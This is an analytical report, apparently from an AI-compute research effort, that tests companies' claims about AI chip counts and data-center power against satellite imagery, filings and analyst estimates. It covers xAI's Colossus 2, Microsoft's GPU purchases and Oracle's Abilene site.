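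Musk said on the same April earnings call that Tesla would have 85,000 active H100s by the end of the year. An Nvidia employee wrote in an email that this "conflicts with bookings", according to a CNBC article reposted by Newsio as *Elon Musk ordered Nvidia to ship thousands of AI chips* (2024). Nvidia could compare the target with Tesla's orders, which outside analysts could not see.

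## xAI's Colossus 2: the one-gigawatt claim of January 2026

Musk's claim that 100,000 chips were online at Colossus 1 was probably a few weeks early. His claims about xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, were months early. He stated the best known one in gigawatts instead of chips, and analysts first tested it by counting cooling equipment in satellite images. A regulatory filing later let them check his claim and their own estimates.

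Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) write in *xAI's Colossus 2* that the project began on March 7, 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse. The site got its electricity from gas turbines at a former Duke Energy power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

### What Musk and xAI announced

On July 22, 2025, in the same post where he put Colossus 1 at 230,000 GPUs, Musk wrote that the "first batch of 550k GB200s & GB300s" at Colossus 2 would start going online in a few weeks (LatestLY quotes the post). He could have meant that the first batch was 550,000 chips, or that it was the first part of a total of 550,000.

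It was also unclear whether the announced figure counted single GPUs or pairs. 3DTested, a technology site, treated each GB200 or GB300 as a two-GPU node and so expected over a million GPUs. That is probably wrong, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that such industry figures usually count single GPUs. Musk's later claims about power also fit single GPUs better. A Blackwell GPU needs 2,080 to 2,258 watts, so 550,000 of them would use 1.14 to 1.24 GW of IT power, while twice as many would need well over 2 GW.

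On January 6, 2026, xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion and that its two Memphis sites had ended 2025 with "over one million H100 GPU equivalents". Eleven days later, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April. He did not say whether he meant IT power, facility power or generator capacity.

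Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, published the next day, treated the gigawatt as an established fact and described the 1.5 GW as the site's future power consumption. An analyst who did the same would have credited Colossus 2 with about 1.16 million H100e, based on the ratio of computing power to IT power that Epoch AI now uses for the site. That is four times Epoch AI's estimate for January, and the difference of almost 900,000 H100e equals 6 to 7 percent of the world's running computing power at the end of 2025.

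### How a count of chillers limits a count of chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center can't run more chips than it can cool. Most of the cooling equipment in a large AI data center stands outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI uses images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which are sharp enough to show single fans. Its analysts identify the type of cooling and count the units and the fans on each one. They then estimate how much heat one unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The model's inputs are the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space.

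The next step converts cooling capacity into IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. It lies between 1 and the site's peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 unless the owner is a hyperscaler or other evidence suggests a different value. Dividing the IT power by the watts per chip gives the largest number of chips that could run, as with CoreWeave's power disclosures.

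This method worked well on the first part of Colossus 2. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers in an image from August 22, 2025, and estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated history of the site, lists 121 chillers on September 8 and also gives 200 MW. In 2026 the SpaceX prospectus put the first cluster at about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW. The analysts had worked out the cluster's size before it came online, but they were partly lucky, because xAI could have chosen to fill only half of the space it could cool.

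The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and it noticed the error only because the building was too small for that much power. Colossus 2 uses air-cooled condensers as well as chillers, so the same mistake was possible there.

Even if the type is right, the specifications suggest that a cooling unit may remove between half and twice the heat the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. Errors in practice have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data. For a new site, Epoch AI expects the estimate of IT power to be right to within a factor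 of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time.

Some equipment doesn't appear in the images. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. At other sites, the owner may install cooling months before the chips arrive, so the ceiling on the chip count is correct but much higher than the number of chips running.

### How much was running in January?

Within days of Musk's post, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that Colossus 2 had about 350 MW of cooling capacity and would probably reach a gigawatt in May, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by 3DTested. Depending on the cooling overhead, 350 MW of cooling supports 250 to 350 MW of IT power, or about 120,000 to 168,000 GB200s. A gigawatt would support around 480,000. Even if every cooling unit had removed twice as much heat as estimated, the site would have had only 700 MW of cooling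 capacity.

Epoch AI now gives a lower figure for the same month, 239 MW of IT power and 278,000 H100e on January 13. It is lower mostly because it measures something different. The 350 MW was the cooling capacity on site, some of which xAI had installed for chips that were not yet running. The January image shows more chillers than the October one, and a nearly complete array of large fans. The 239 MW is the power needed by the first cluster of 110,000 GB200s, which Epoch AI could calculate once SpaceX had published the cluster's size.

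Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power, or about 335 MW of facility power once cooling and electrical losses are added. That is a quarter to a third of the gigawatt Musk had claimed. Colossus 1 had another 340 MW of IT power, for a total of 579 MW across the two sites.

The site's generating capacity may have been closer to a gigawatt. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found seven 35 MW turbines (245 MW in total) operating in Southaven in September 2025. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, put the site's capacity at about 1.3 GW by mid-May 2026 and estimated from satellite images that it had 59 turbines. If xAI added turbines at a steady rate between those dates, it had almost 800 MW in mid-January. Musk could have rounded this up to a gigawatt, but a gigawatt training cluster also needs enough chips to use that power.

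xAI's claim of a million H100e at the end of 2025 has a similar problem. Epoch AI's estimates are 276,000 H100e for Colossus 1 and 278,000 for Colossus 2, or 554,000 together. xAI could have used a more generous conversion. Giving each Blackwell GPU twice the weight, as an analyst would by using its 4-bit speed or by dividing its sparse speed by the H100's dense one, raises the total to about 908,000. xAI could also have counted its next 110,000 GPUs before they were running, which at the usual weight gives 832,000. Neither change alone reaches a million, but the two together easily exceed it.

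### The clusters in the SpaceX prospectus

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and described both sites in the prospectus for its stock market listing. As with CoreWeave's prospectus, a false figure could lead to lawsuits. The table shows the parts of Colossus 2 that the filing lists, as Epoch AI quotes them, with the calculated power per GPU.

| Part of Colossus 2 | GPUs | "Compute power" | Power per GPU |
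|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW | 1,909 W |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 2,000 W |
| Next phase | At least 220,000 more GB300s | Over 400 MW | About 1,820 W |

These figures confirm that SpaceX counts single GPUs. A superchip with two GPUs would need close to 4,000 watts.

Epoch AI calculates "compute power" by adding 14 percent to the draw of the GPU servers to account for other computing equipment. This turns the 210 MW of the first cluster into 239 MW, the 430 MW of the first two clusters into 490 MW, and the 830 MW of all three parts into 946 MW, which are exactly the figures Epoch AI publishes for January, April and June 2026. Its estimates of computing power also follow from the filing, since 110,000 GPUs at 2.53 H100e each make 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 therefore don't independently confirm SpaceX's, because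 both come from the same source.

The images provide some independent support, mainly for the dates. Epoch AI dates the first cluster to October 19, 2025, when the turbines in Southaven looked connected, and the second to April 6, 2026, when the first array of large fans was working. Earlier posts by Musk also support the October date.

That date helps explain another claim in SpaceX's prospectus, that xAI brought the first cluster online in 91 days, compared with about two years for a typical new 100 MW data center. Ninety-one days before October 19 is July 20, around when workers were installing the first racks. Counting from the purchase of the warehouse in March, the work took 226 days, which is still very fast but is the fairer figure to compare with a whole construction project.

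The clusters in the filing don't make up xAI's whole fleet. The Decoder adds the three parts of Colossus 2 to the 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 and gets about 540,000 GPUs, including planned ones. This omits the 130,000 chips that xAI later added to Colossus 1, which bring the total to about 670,000.

### Testing the 1.0 gigawatt of "Nameplate Compute Draw"

The prospectus also introduces a measure of its own, which SpaceX uses to report its progress to investors:

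Nameplate Compute Draw = GPUs installed in SpaceX's data centers × all-in power draw per GPU

SpaceX says the measure reflects installed capacity, not actual consumption, and excludes cooling, lighting and losses in power distribution. It is therefore close to IT power, except that it includes installed chips that are not yet switched on. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so a site with a gigawatt of installed chips may use only 600 to 800 MW.

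Nameplate Compute Draw reached 1.0 GW on March 31, 2026, and the prospectus attributes about that much to both Memphis sites together. This is the best evidence against Musk's January claim because it comes from his own company. If the two sites had 1.0 GW of installed GPUs at the end of March and Colossus 1 accounted for about 0.3 GW, Colossus 2 had around 0.7 GW. It can't have had a full gigawatt ten weeks earlier unless xAI had since removed chips. The prospectus still calls xAI the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", which could be true only if the two sites worked as one machine.

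Even the 1.0 GW is more than the known chips can account for:

| Calculation for the end of March 2026 | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that the prospectus describes as built | 130 MW | 430 MW | 560 MW |
| All known chips, at the prospectus's watts per GPU | 317 MW | 430 MW | 747 MW |
| Epoch AI's IT power | 340 MW | 490 MW | 830 MW |
| SpaceX's Nameplate Compute Draw | Not separated | Not separated | 1,000 MW |

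The first total is low mainly because it leaves out those 130,000 later chips at Colossus 1. Most of the remaining difference between the second and third totals comes from the 14 percent that Epoch AI adds for other computing equipment. Epoch AI's total is still 170 MW lower than SpaceX's. Rounding could account for up to 50 MW of that gap, since 950 MW rounds to 1.0 GW.

Cooling probably doesn't explain the gap, because SpaceX's definition explicitly excludes it and a company is unlikely to have contradicted its own definition in a prospectus. If cooling were included, the figures would nearly match, since 830 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2 becomes 996 MW of facility power.

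SpaceX may instead have assigned more power to each GPU. If the Hopper chips at Colossus 1 needed 278 MW, as Epoch AI estimates, the 250,000 Blackwells at the two sites would have to draw almost 2,900 watts each to reach a gigawatt. The filing's figures for the clusters are 1,909 and 2,000 watts per GPU, or up to 2,280 watts with the extra 14 percent.

A more likely explanation is that xAI had already installed some GPUs from the next phase. A gap of 120 to 170 MW corresponds to about 53,000 to 75,000 GB300s, a quarter to a third of the 220,000 planned. Epoch AI estimates that all 220,000 were in place by June 15, so many of them must have arrived in the spring. The prospectus describes them as a future expansion, which is evidence against this explanation, although a company could describe a partly complete phase that way.

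SpaceX's figures for other dates also fit. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had 1.4 GW at the end of June 2026, up from 400 MW a year earlier. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites total 1,286 MW for June 2026 and 278 MW for June 2025, which are 114 MW and 122 MW below SpaceX's figures. About half of the 2025 gap probably comes from the 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, which Musk described in mid-June but Epoch AI counts as running only from July 22.

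The gap stayed between roughly 110 and 170 MW while the fleet more than tripled. If SpaceX had assigned too much power to every GPU, the gap should have grown with the fleet. It would have stayed about the same size if new chips kept arriving as earlier ones came online, leaving a similar number waiting to start each time. The evidence is thin because SpaceX rounds its figures to the nearest 100 MW, but it suggests that the gap came from installed chips that were not yet running. Analysts estimating how many chips are in operation should therefore treat Nameplate Compute Draw as an upper limit, about 10 to 20 percent too high in 2026.

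### When Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt

Epoch AI estimates that the site had 946 MW of IT power and 1.11 million H100e on June 15, 2026. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the turbines about 900 MW. Neither figure depends on chip counts, and both are close enough to 946 MW to make it believable. They also rule out the possibility that most of the third part of Colossus 2 had not been built.

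Most of the turbines were temporary. According to Cleanview, Mississippi's environmental regulator had issued a permit in March for 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 GW, but xAI had installed none of them by mid-May. An analyst who added the permitted generators to the 1.3 GW already on site would have nearly doubled the estimate of the site's power supply.

It is unclear exactly when Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt. A later list by Epoch AI still had the site at 946 MW, behind Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. By this measure, Amazon reached a gigawatt first. But Epoch AI's entry for Colossus 2 relied on images from June, so the site may have passed a gigawatt unnoticed. Colossus 2 still led in computing power, with 1.11 million H100e to New Carlisle's 818,000, because Amazon's Trainium chips do less computing per watt.

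Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of IT power by December 6, 2026, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* (TMTPost). The figure probably comes from Epoch AI, since the report's numbers for two rival sites match Epoch AI's exactly. That much power would support 552,000 to 599,000 Blackwell GPUs, so the site had probably reached the 550,000 Musk announced in July 2025.

The delays depend on what each claim meant. The table measures each delay from the date on which, according to Musk or xAI, the claim was or would be true. The claim about 550,000 GPUs had no deadline, so the table measures its delay from the date of the post.

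| Claim | Claimed or promised for | Fulfilled, on the evidence above | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GB200s online | "A few weeks" after July 22, 2025 | About October 19, 2025 | About two months |
| 550,000 GPUs | No date given | Between June and December 2026 | 11 to 16 months after the post |
| One million H100e at both sites | December 31, 2025 | Between April and June 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
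| 1 GW, if Musk meant installed chips at both sites | January 17, 2026 | By March 31, 2026 | Up to 10 weeks |
| 1 GW, if he meant facility power at Colossus 2 | January 17, 2026 | Between April and June 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
| 1 GW, if he meant IT power at Colossus 2 | January 17, 2026 | Between June and December 2026 | 5 to 11 months |
| 1.5 GW of IT power at Colossus 2 | April 2026 | February 2027, as Epoch AI projects | About 10 months |

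The last row could still change. Epoch AI expects a third building to bring the site to 1,531 MW and 1.82 million H100e in February 2027. It foresees only about 1,390 MW of cooling from the building plans, so its projection assumes that xAI will add mobile coolers. By SpaceX's own measure, all its data centers together had reached 1.7 GW by September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Subtracting roughly 0.3 GW for Colossus 1 leaves about 1.4 GW of installed chips at Colossus 2, five months after Musk's deadline for 1.5 GW.

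Musk later said on SpaceX's second-quarter earnings call that capacity would be closer to 10 GW than 5 GW by the end of 2027, The Decoder reported. On November 29, he posted that a new high-voltage connection to TVA would give Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), TVA had not confirmed any amount or date, and its last documented approval was for "above 100 MW".

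A week later, he wrote that the site's IT power would double in about 30 days. TMTPost calculates that this would bring it to around 2.5 GW. To do this, xAI would have to add more than 40 MW a day. It added 300 MW between mid-June and early December, or less than 2 MW a day. In its fastest period, from April to June, it averaged between 6 and 7 MW a day.

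## Microsoft: purchases counted by analysts and by Nvidia

Microsoft probably owns more Nvidia chips than any other company, but it does not appear to have ever published a total. Its executives describe single machines, growth rates and capacity in gigawatts. The counts have come from analysts and Nvidia.

Microsoft's most exact chip count is for one computer, Eagle, which it benchmarked in November 2023. Eagle had 1,800 servers with eight H100s each, or 14,400 chips. Mark Russinovich, a senior Azure engineer, called it a "tiny fraction" of a larger machine. In May 2024, he said that Microsoft had since been adding "the equivalent of five of those supercomputers" every month. Lockwood, in *Microsoft supercomputers*, calculates that this amounts to 30 Eagles in six months. That would be 432,000 H100s, if Russinovich meant only H100s and only chips already installed.

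A year later, Scott Guthrie, another Microsoft executive, showed a building under construction that he said "will run" a single cluster of "hundreds of thousands" of GB200s. Lockwood matched the pictures to a 450 MW site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. At 2,080 watts per GPU, 450 MW of IT power could run about 216,000 GB200s. If the 450 MW is the power for the whole facility, and cooling and losses add 40 percent to the IT load, the limit is about 155,000. The site could therefore power only the low end of "hundreds of thousands."

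### Omdia's and Bloomberg's estimates

In December 2024, the Financial Times published Omdia's estimates of how many Nvidia Hopper chips the largest buyers had bought that year (reposted by Today in the Markets as *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*). Omdia bases its estimates on companies' capital spending, server shipments and supply chain information. Nvidia declined to comment on the numbers (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*).

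Bloomberg's analysts estimated shares of Nvidia's revenue instead of chips. Epoch AI combines the two sources:

| Buyer | Omdia's count of Hoppers, 2024 | Omdia's counts as a share of Nvidia's total revenue | Bloomberg's share of total revenue | Epoch AI's share of data center revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% | 11% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8% |
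| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 8% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | No estimate | About 5% |

The third column scales Omdia's counts to a combined 45 percent, as in the estimate for Meta. Epoch AI chose this figure to agree with Bloomberg's, which gives four firms a combined 41.4 percent, excluding Oracle. Because the total was chosen to agree, only the split between buyers can be used to compare the two sources.

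Epoch AI then averages the two columns and divides by 0.88, because data center products brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and the cloud companies presumably bought no gaming chips. For Microsoft, the average of 18.6 percent becomes 21 percent. For Google, the same calculation gives a little under 7 percent, which Epoch AI generously rounds up to 8.

Analysts can check Microsoft's share against its capital spending because the company relies mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. A 21 percent share would have taken about 30 percent of Microsoft's capital spending in 2024. In 2025, it would have cost about $42 billion, or 38 percent of the roughly $110 billion that Microsoft spent. Epoch AI finds this increase plausible for a company building more AI data centers. Its alternative model, which starts from the spending, gives a share of 18 percent. The difference between the two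 shares amounts to about 290,000 H100e of purchases in 2025.

Microsoft's capital spending in one quarter is also consistent with the higher share. The company spent $34.9 billion in the three months to September 2025, roughly half of it on processors and other server and network equipment, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). Buying 21 percent of Nvidia's data center products would have cost about $10.5 billion in an average quarter that year, well within that half. But these checks are not fully independent of the estimates, because Omdia used capital spending to make its counts.

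Russinovich's statement of May 2024 suggests that Omdia's count is too low. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft's purchases in 2024 were more than triple those of 2023, so it bought at most about 160,000 Hoppers in 2023. If it bought Omdia's 485,000 evenly through 2024, it would have had around 360,000 in total by the end of May, fewer than the 432,000 that Russinovich seemed to claim for six months alone. He may have included other chips, but figures from Nvidia also point to an undercount.

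### Nvidia's count of the cloud companies' orders

Nvidia sometimes announces its customers' chip counts. In his March 2025 keynote, Huang compared the 1.3 million Hoppers that the top four US cloud companies took in 2024 with their 3.6 million Blackwell dies, or 1.8 million packages. According to Rev, he named the four by their cloud services, which belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The slide (NVIDIA, 2025) carries the note "2-GPUs per Chip", which confirms that the 3.6 million figure counts dies.

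The Blackwell figure counted orders, but Huang introduced the slide as showing "hopper shipments". *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year* (Zuhair, 2025) then reported that Nvidia had shipped all 3.6 million. The day after Huang's presentation, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research told him that 1.8 million chips would be worth about $50 billion to $70 billion, which seemed like a lot. Huang answered that the number "is what they have ordered from us", as transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC Financial Analyst Q&A* (2025).

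The slide therefore compared a year of Hopper shipments with Blackwell orders that had no clear starting date. Some of the orders may have been months old. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s by August 2024. Huang said he had shown the comparison because investors had heard rumors that cloud companies were cutting back, and he wanted to answer them without giving a sales forecast.

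The orders were still a good guide to the companies' purchases for the rest of the year. Counted as GB200s, the 1.8 million packages equal 4.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 9.5 million H100e in 2025, and that the four cloud companies bought 46 to 50 percent of that, or 4.4 million to 4.8 million. Their purchases included some Hoppers, so Nvidia probably delivered part of the order in 2026. An analyst who added the order to the companies' fleets in March 2025 would have counted about a year's worth of purchases before most of the chips arrived.

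The Hopper figure is more useful for estimating Microsoft's fleet because it covers chips that Nvidia had shipped. Omdia's counts for the same four companies add up to 975,000, a quarter less than Nvidia's 1.3 million. Nvidia's figure fits Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024. The four companies would then have bought 48 percent of them, in line with the 45 to 50 percent of data center revenue that Nvidia attributed to large cloud companies that year.

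Epoch AI suspects that Omdia counted only part of 2024, and a count that stopped at the end of September would explain a gap of this size. Omdia's dollar figures support this. It put the world's spending on servers in 2024 at $229 billion, with 43 percent, or about $98 billion, going to Nvidia. Divided among 2.7 million Hoppers, that is $36,000 each, a believable price. If Omdia's counts were complete and the four companies had bought 48 percent of the total, Nvidia would have sold only about 2 million Hoppers, at $48,000 each. Omdia's count could also be low because it tracks server shipments, and Nvidia ships a chip before the assembler ships the server.

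These sources give three estimates of Microsoft's purchases:

| Method | Hoppers bought by Microsoft in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Omdia's count | 485,000 |
| Epoch AI's share, 21 percent of 2.7 million | 567,000 |
| Nvidia's 1.3 million, divided in Omdia's proportions | 647,000 |

The last is probably the best for 2024, because it takes only the proportions from Omdia. It is not exact, because when Nvidia sells chips through server makers, it has to estimate who ends up with them from purchase orders and other records. Meta was not one of the four companies, so the comparison can't show whether Omdia's figure of 224,000 for Meta was also too low.

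### The leaked target of 1.8 million GPUs

Microsoft set a target for its whole fleet but did not announce it. In April 2024, Business Insider reported on an internal document that set a goal of 1.8 million GPUs by December. Summaries of the report disagree about the starting point. TheFly's *Microsoft internally targeting 1.8M GPUs by December, Insider says* (2024) says Microsoft meant to triple its GPUs that year, which implies that it started with 600,000. TrendForce's *Microsoft Reportedly Stockpiling AI Chips to Boost Hardware Capability* (2024) says it meant to double them, from 900,000.

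"Triple" is more likely to be correct. Microsoft had already doubled its accelerators over the previous year, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft has huge plans to expand its data center output*, and TrendForce may have confused that increase with the planned one.

The same documents contained a power plan, which outlets also interpreted differently. TechRadar described a doubling and then a tripling of Azure's capacity. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to double new data center capacity this year* applied the doubling to the capacity added in each half-year, with 1 GW due in six months and 1.5 GW in the next fiscal half-year. The two accounts are consistent if Microsoft had added 0.5 GW in late 2023 and planned to add twice and then three times that amount, for a total of 2.5 GW in 2024. Another 1.2 million H100s would have needed about 1.8 GW, so the plan included enough power for them.

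Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed the target or reported whether it met it, but it probably fell short. Omdia estimates that Microsoft bought 96,000 AMD chips in 2024. Together with the 485,000 to 647,000 Hoppers, that makes 581,000 to 743,000 new GPUs. If Microsoft started the year with 600,000 GPUs, it would have finished with 1.2 million to 1.3 million. It could have reached 1.8 million only if it had started with 900,000, bought the largest estimated number of Hoppers and counted the roughly 200,000 Maia chips, which it designed itself, that Omdia believes it installed that year. Purchases of smaller or older GPUs could narrow the gap, but they would add little computing power.

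Even if Microsoft had met its target of 1.8 million GPUs, that number would have been a poor basis for estimating its computing power. At most about 160,000 of the 600,000 GPUs Microsoft started with were Hoppers from 2023, and an older A100 counts for about a third of an H100. If all the new chips had been H100s, the total would have been around 1.5 million H100e.

### Chips without a powered building

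Applying Epoch AI's shares to Nvidia's sales gives Microsoft about 1.15 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024 and 3.15 million a year later. The second figure could be too low, because Epoch AI also writes that xAI's 550,000 H100e were between a seventh and a quarter of what each of the top four hyperscalers owned in Nvidia chips. If Microsoft was the largest of the four, it would have owned about 3.9 million. The comparison is loose, though, since Epoch AI's own figures for Meta fall outside that range.

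Both figures count chips bought. In December 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he was short of power but "not chip-supply constrained". According to Confino, he was optimistic that the power shortage would ease in the first half of 2025. In late 2025, he was still describing a power shortage.

In an interview alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Nadella was asked whether the industry might soon have too much computing power, and he said that electrical power was the bigger issue. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reported this as a plain statement that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in. The longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella* is conditional: a company that can't build fast enough near a source of power "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". But Nadella, who gave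 no number of chips, went on to call this "my problem today" and said that he lacked "warm shells", meaning data center buildings ready to receive chips.

The remark makes a long deployment lag more likely for Microsoft than for a company with buildings waiting. If Microsoft's Nvidia fleet grew by the same percentage each quarter during 2025, from 1.15 million to 3.15 million H100e, a lag of one quarter would leave 2.45 million running at the end of the year, and a lag of two quarters would leave 1.9 million. The other 700,000 to 1.25 million would have been in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, which is more than xAI's entire running fleet at the time. An analyst who treated Microsoft's purchases as running chips would overestimate its working fleet by 29 to 66 percent.

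Microsoft also rents chips in other companies' buildings, so its purchases don't include all the computing capacity it uses. By November 2025, it had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). About $23 billion of this was for Nscale, a British company that was to give Microsoft access to about 200,000 GB300s in Europe and Texas.

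That works out to $115,000 per GPU, far above the purchase price, presumably because the payments also cover buildings, electricity and several years of service. At the same rate, $60 billion would rent about 520,000 GPUs. Dividing $60 billion by a purchase price of $50,000 per GPU would instead give 1.2 million.

### Disclosures in 2026

Microsoft now reports growth in gigawatts. It told investors that it added nearly 1 GW of "total capacity" in the last quarter of 2025. According to Microsoft (2026), it added another gigawatt in the second quarter of 2026 and was on track to roughly double its capacity in two years. Adding a gigawatt a quarter for two years would add 8 GW, which implies that it started with about 8 GW. Much of that must run ordinary cloud services, because 8 GW of IT power could support 5.4 million H100s, far more than Microsoft had bought.

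The new gigawatt limits how many GPUs Microsoft could have switched on in the second quarter. If all of it was IT power for GB200s, it could run about 481,000 of them, or 1.2 million H100e. Spending gives a similar limit. Microsoft spent $41 billion on capital in the quarter, about two-thirds of it on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and general-purpose processors. At $50,000 per GPU, that two-thirds could have bought at most 550,000. The true number was probably well below both limits, since the money and the power also went to ordinary servers and Microsoft said that component prices had risen.

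Growth in electrical power also understates growth in computing power. According to Directions on Microsoft, Nadella said in October 2025 that Microsoft would increase its AI capacity by 80 percent in the fiscal year to June 2026. He probably meant electrical power. A GB200 needs about 820 watts of IT power per H100e, compared with 1,472 for an H100. If a company with only H100s added 80 percent more electrical power and used it all for GB200s, its computing power would rise by about 140 percent.

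Microsoft also reported that over the fiscal year it cut "dock-to-live" time, the time between a new GPU's arrival at a data center and its operation, by nearly 50 percent in its largest regions. This should raise the share of its chips that are running. But Microsoft did not give the time in days, and the measure excludes time that chips spend at a server assembler or in storage elsewhere. Microsoft's customers should still expect shortages of cloud capacity, according to Foley (2026), so faster installation has not yet let the company catch up with demand.

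## Oracle's 400,000 chips for Abilene and the sites due in 2026

As with Microsoft, the best-known count of Oracle's chips came from outside the company. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on around 400,000 Nvidia GB200s for a data center in Abilene, Texas, and rent the computing power to OpenAI. The newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data center program involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Oracle has since told investors how much of the site it has delivered, so outsiders can track the progress of the reported order until the chips are running.

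### The price and the count

The reported $40 billion for 400,000 GPUs works out to $100,000 each, but Epoch AI notes that GB200 racks typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, including networking. At that price, 400,000 GPUs should cost about $20 billion. The group suggests that the $40 billion included a later expansion of the site or equipment other than computers.

The discrepancy would disappear if the 400,000 chips were superchips rather than GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) gives this interpretation, which would mean 800,000 GPUs at $50,000 each.

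But the site could not power 800,000 GPUs. SiliconANGLE gives its planned consumption as 1.2 GW, or only 1,500 watts per GPU at that count, and a B200 needs 2,080 watts of IT power before any cooling. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Crusoe, which built the site, disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 400,000 across all eight buildings. The order was therefore almost certainly for single GPUs, and it covered the whole planned site.

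Buildings and cooling can't account for all of the extra money, because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of the entire eight-building site at $31.2 billion. A planned expansion is a more likely explanation. OpenAI had intended to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 GW before it moved that capacity elsewhere. A site of that size would have about 1.47 GW of IT power, and its servers and networking would cost $38 billion at the $26 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI assumes. The match with the reported sum may be a coincidence, since the Financial Times tied the money to 400,000 chips.

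Oracle had not spent $40 billion on Abilene's chips by the end of 2025. Its total capital spending was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Dividing the reported $40 billion by the usual price of a GPU would have given twice as many GPUs as the site was designed to hold.

### Deliveries at Abilene

The table compares statements by Oracle and Crusoe with Epoch AI's current estimates, converted from H100e to GPUs at 2.53 H100e each.

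| Date | Reported by Oracle or Crusoe | GPUs running, on Epoch AI's current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | First phase live | About 50,000 |
| December 2025 | More than 96,000 GB200s received | About 100,000 |
| April 22, 2026 | 200 MW operational | About 100,000 |
| June 10, 2026 | 42% of total capacity delivered | About 200,000 |
| September 10, 2026 | 75% of total capacity delivered | About 300,000 |
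| November 1, 2026 | No figure | About 400,000 |

The December figure comes from Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*, and the June one from Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call*. Oracle uses "delivered" to mean capacity handed over to a customer. Epoch AI assumes the chips are installed and ready to use by that point, which is a much later stage than delivery from Nvidia.

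Oracle's figures are consistent. In September 2026, its co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said the company had delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in the latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Oracle therefore delivered about 69,000 in the earlier quarter. Adding both quarters to the 96,000 from December gives 296,000, close to the 300,000 that six full buildings would hold. The match also implies that Oracle delivered almost nothing at Abilene between December and the end of February, which fits its April statement that 200 MW was operational.

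Epoch AI missed this pause at first, estimating in April 2026 that four buildings were already running, with about 0.5 million H100e. It now estimates that only two were running in March, with 255,000 H100e. The other two looked complete in a satellite image from March 24, but fewer cars were parked beside them, and Oracle's statement in April implied that they were not yet in use. Epoch AI now estimates that they started running in late May. That may still be slightly early, since 42 percent of the site on June 10 is about 168,000 GPUs, not the 200,000 that four full buildings would hold.

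Epoch AI's estimate for September 2025 had also been too high. It wrote in its ownership methodology that about 100,000 Blackwells were installed by then, but its history of the site now shows only the first building running that month. Oracle took about three more months to reach 100,000.

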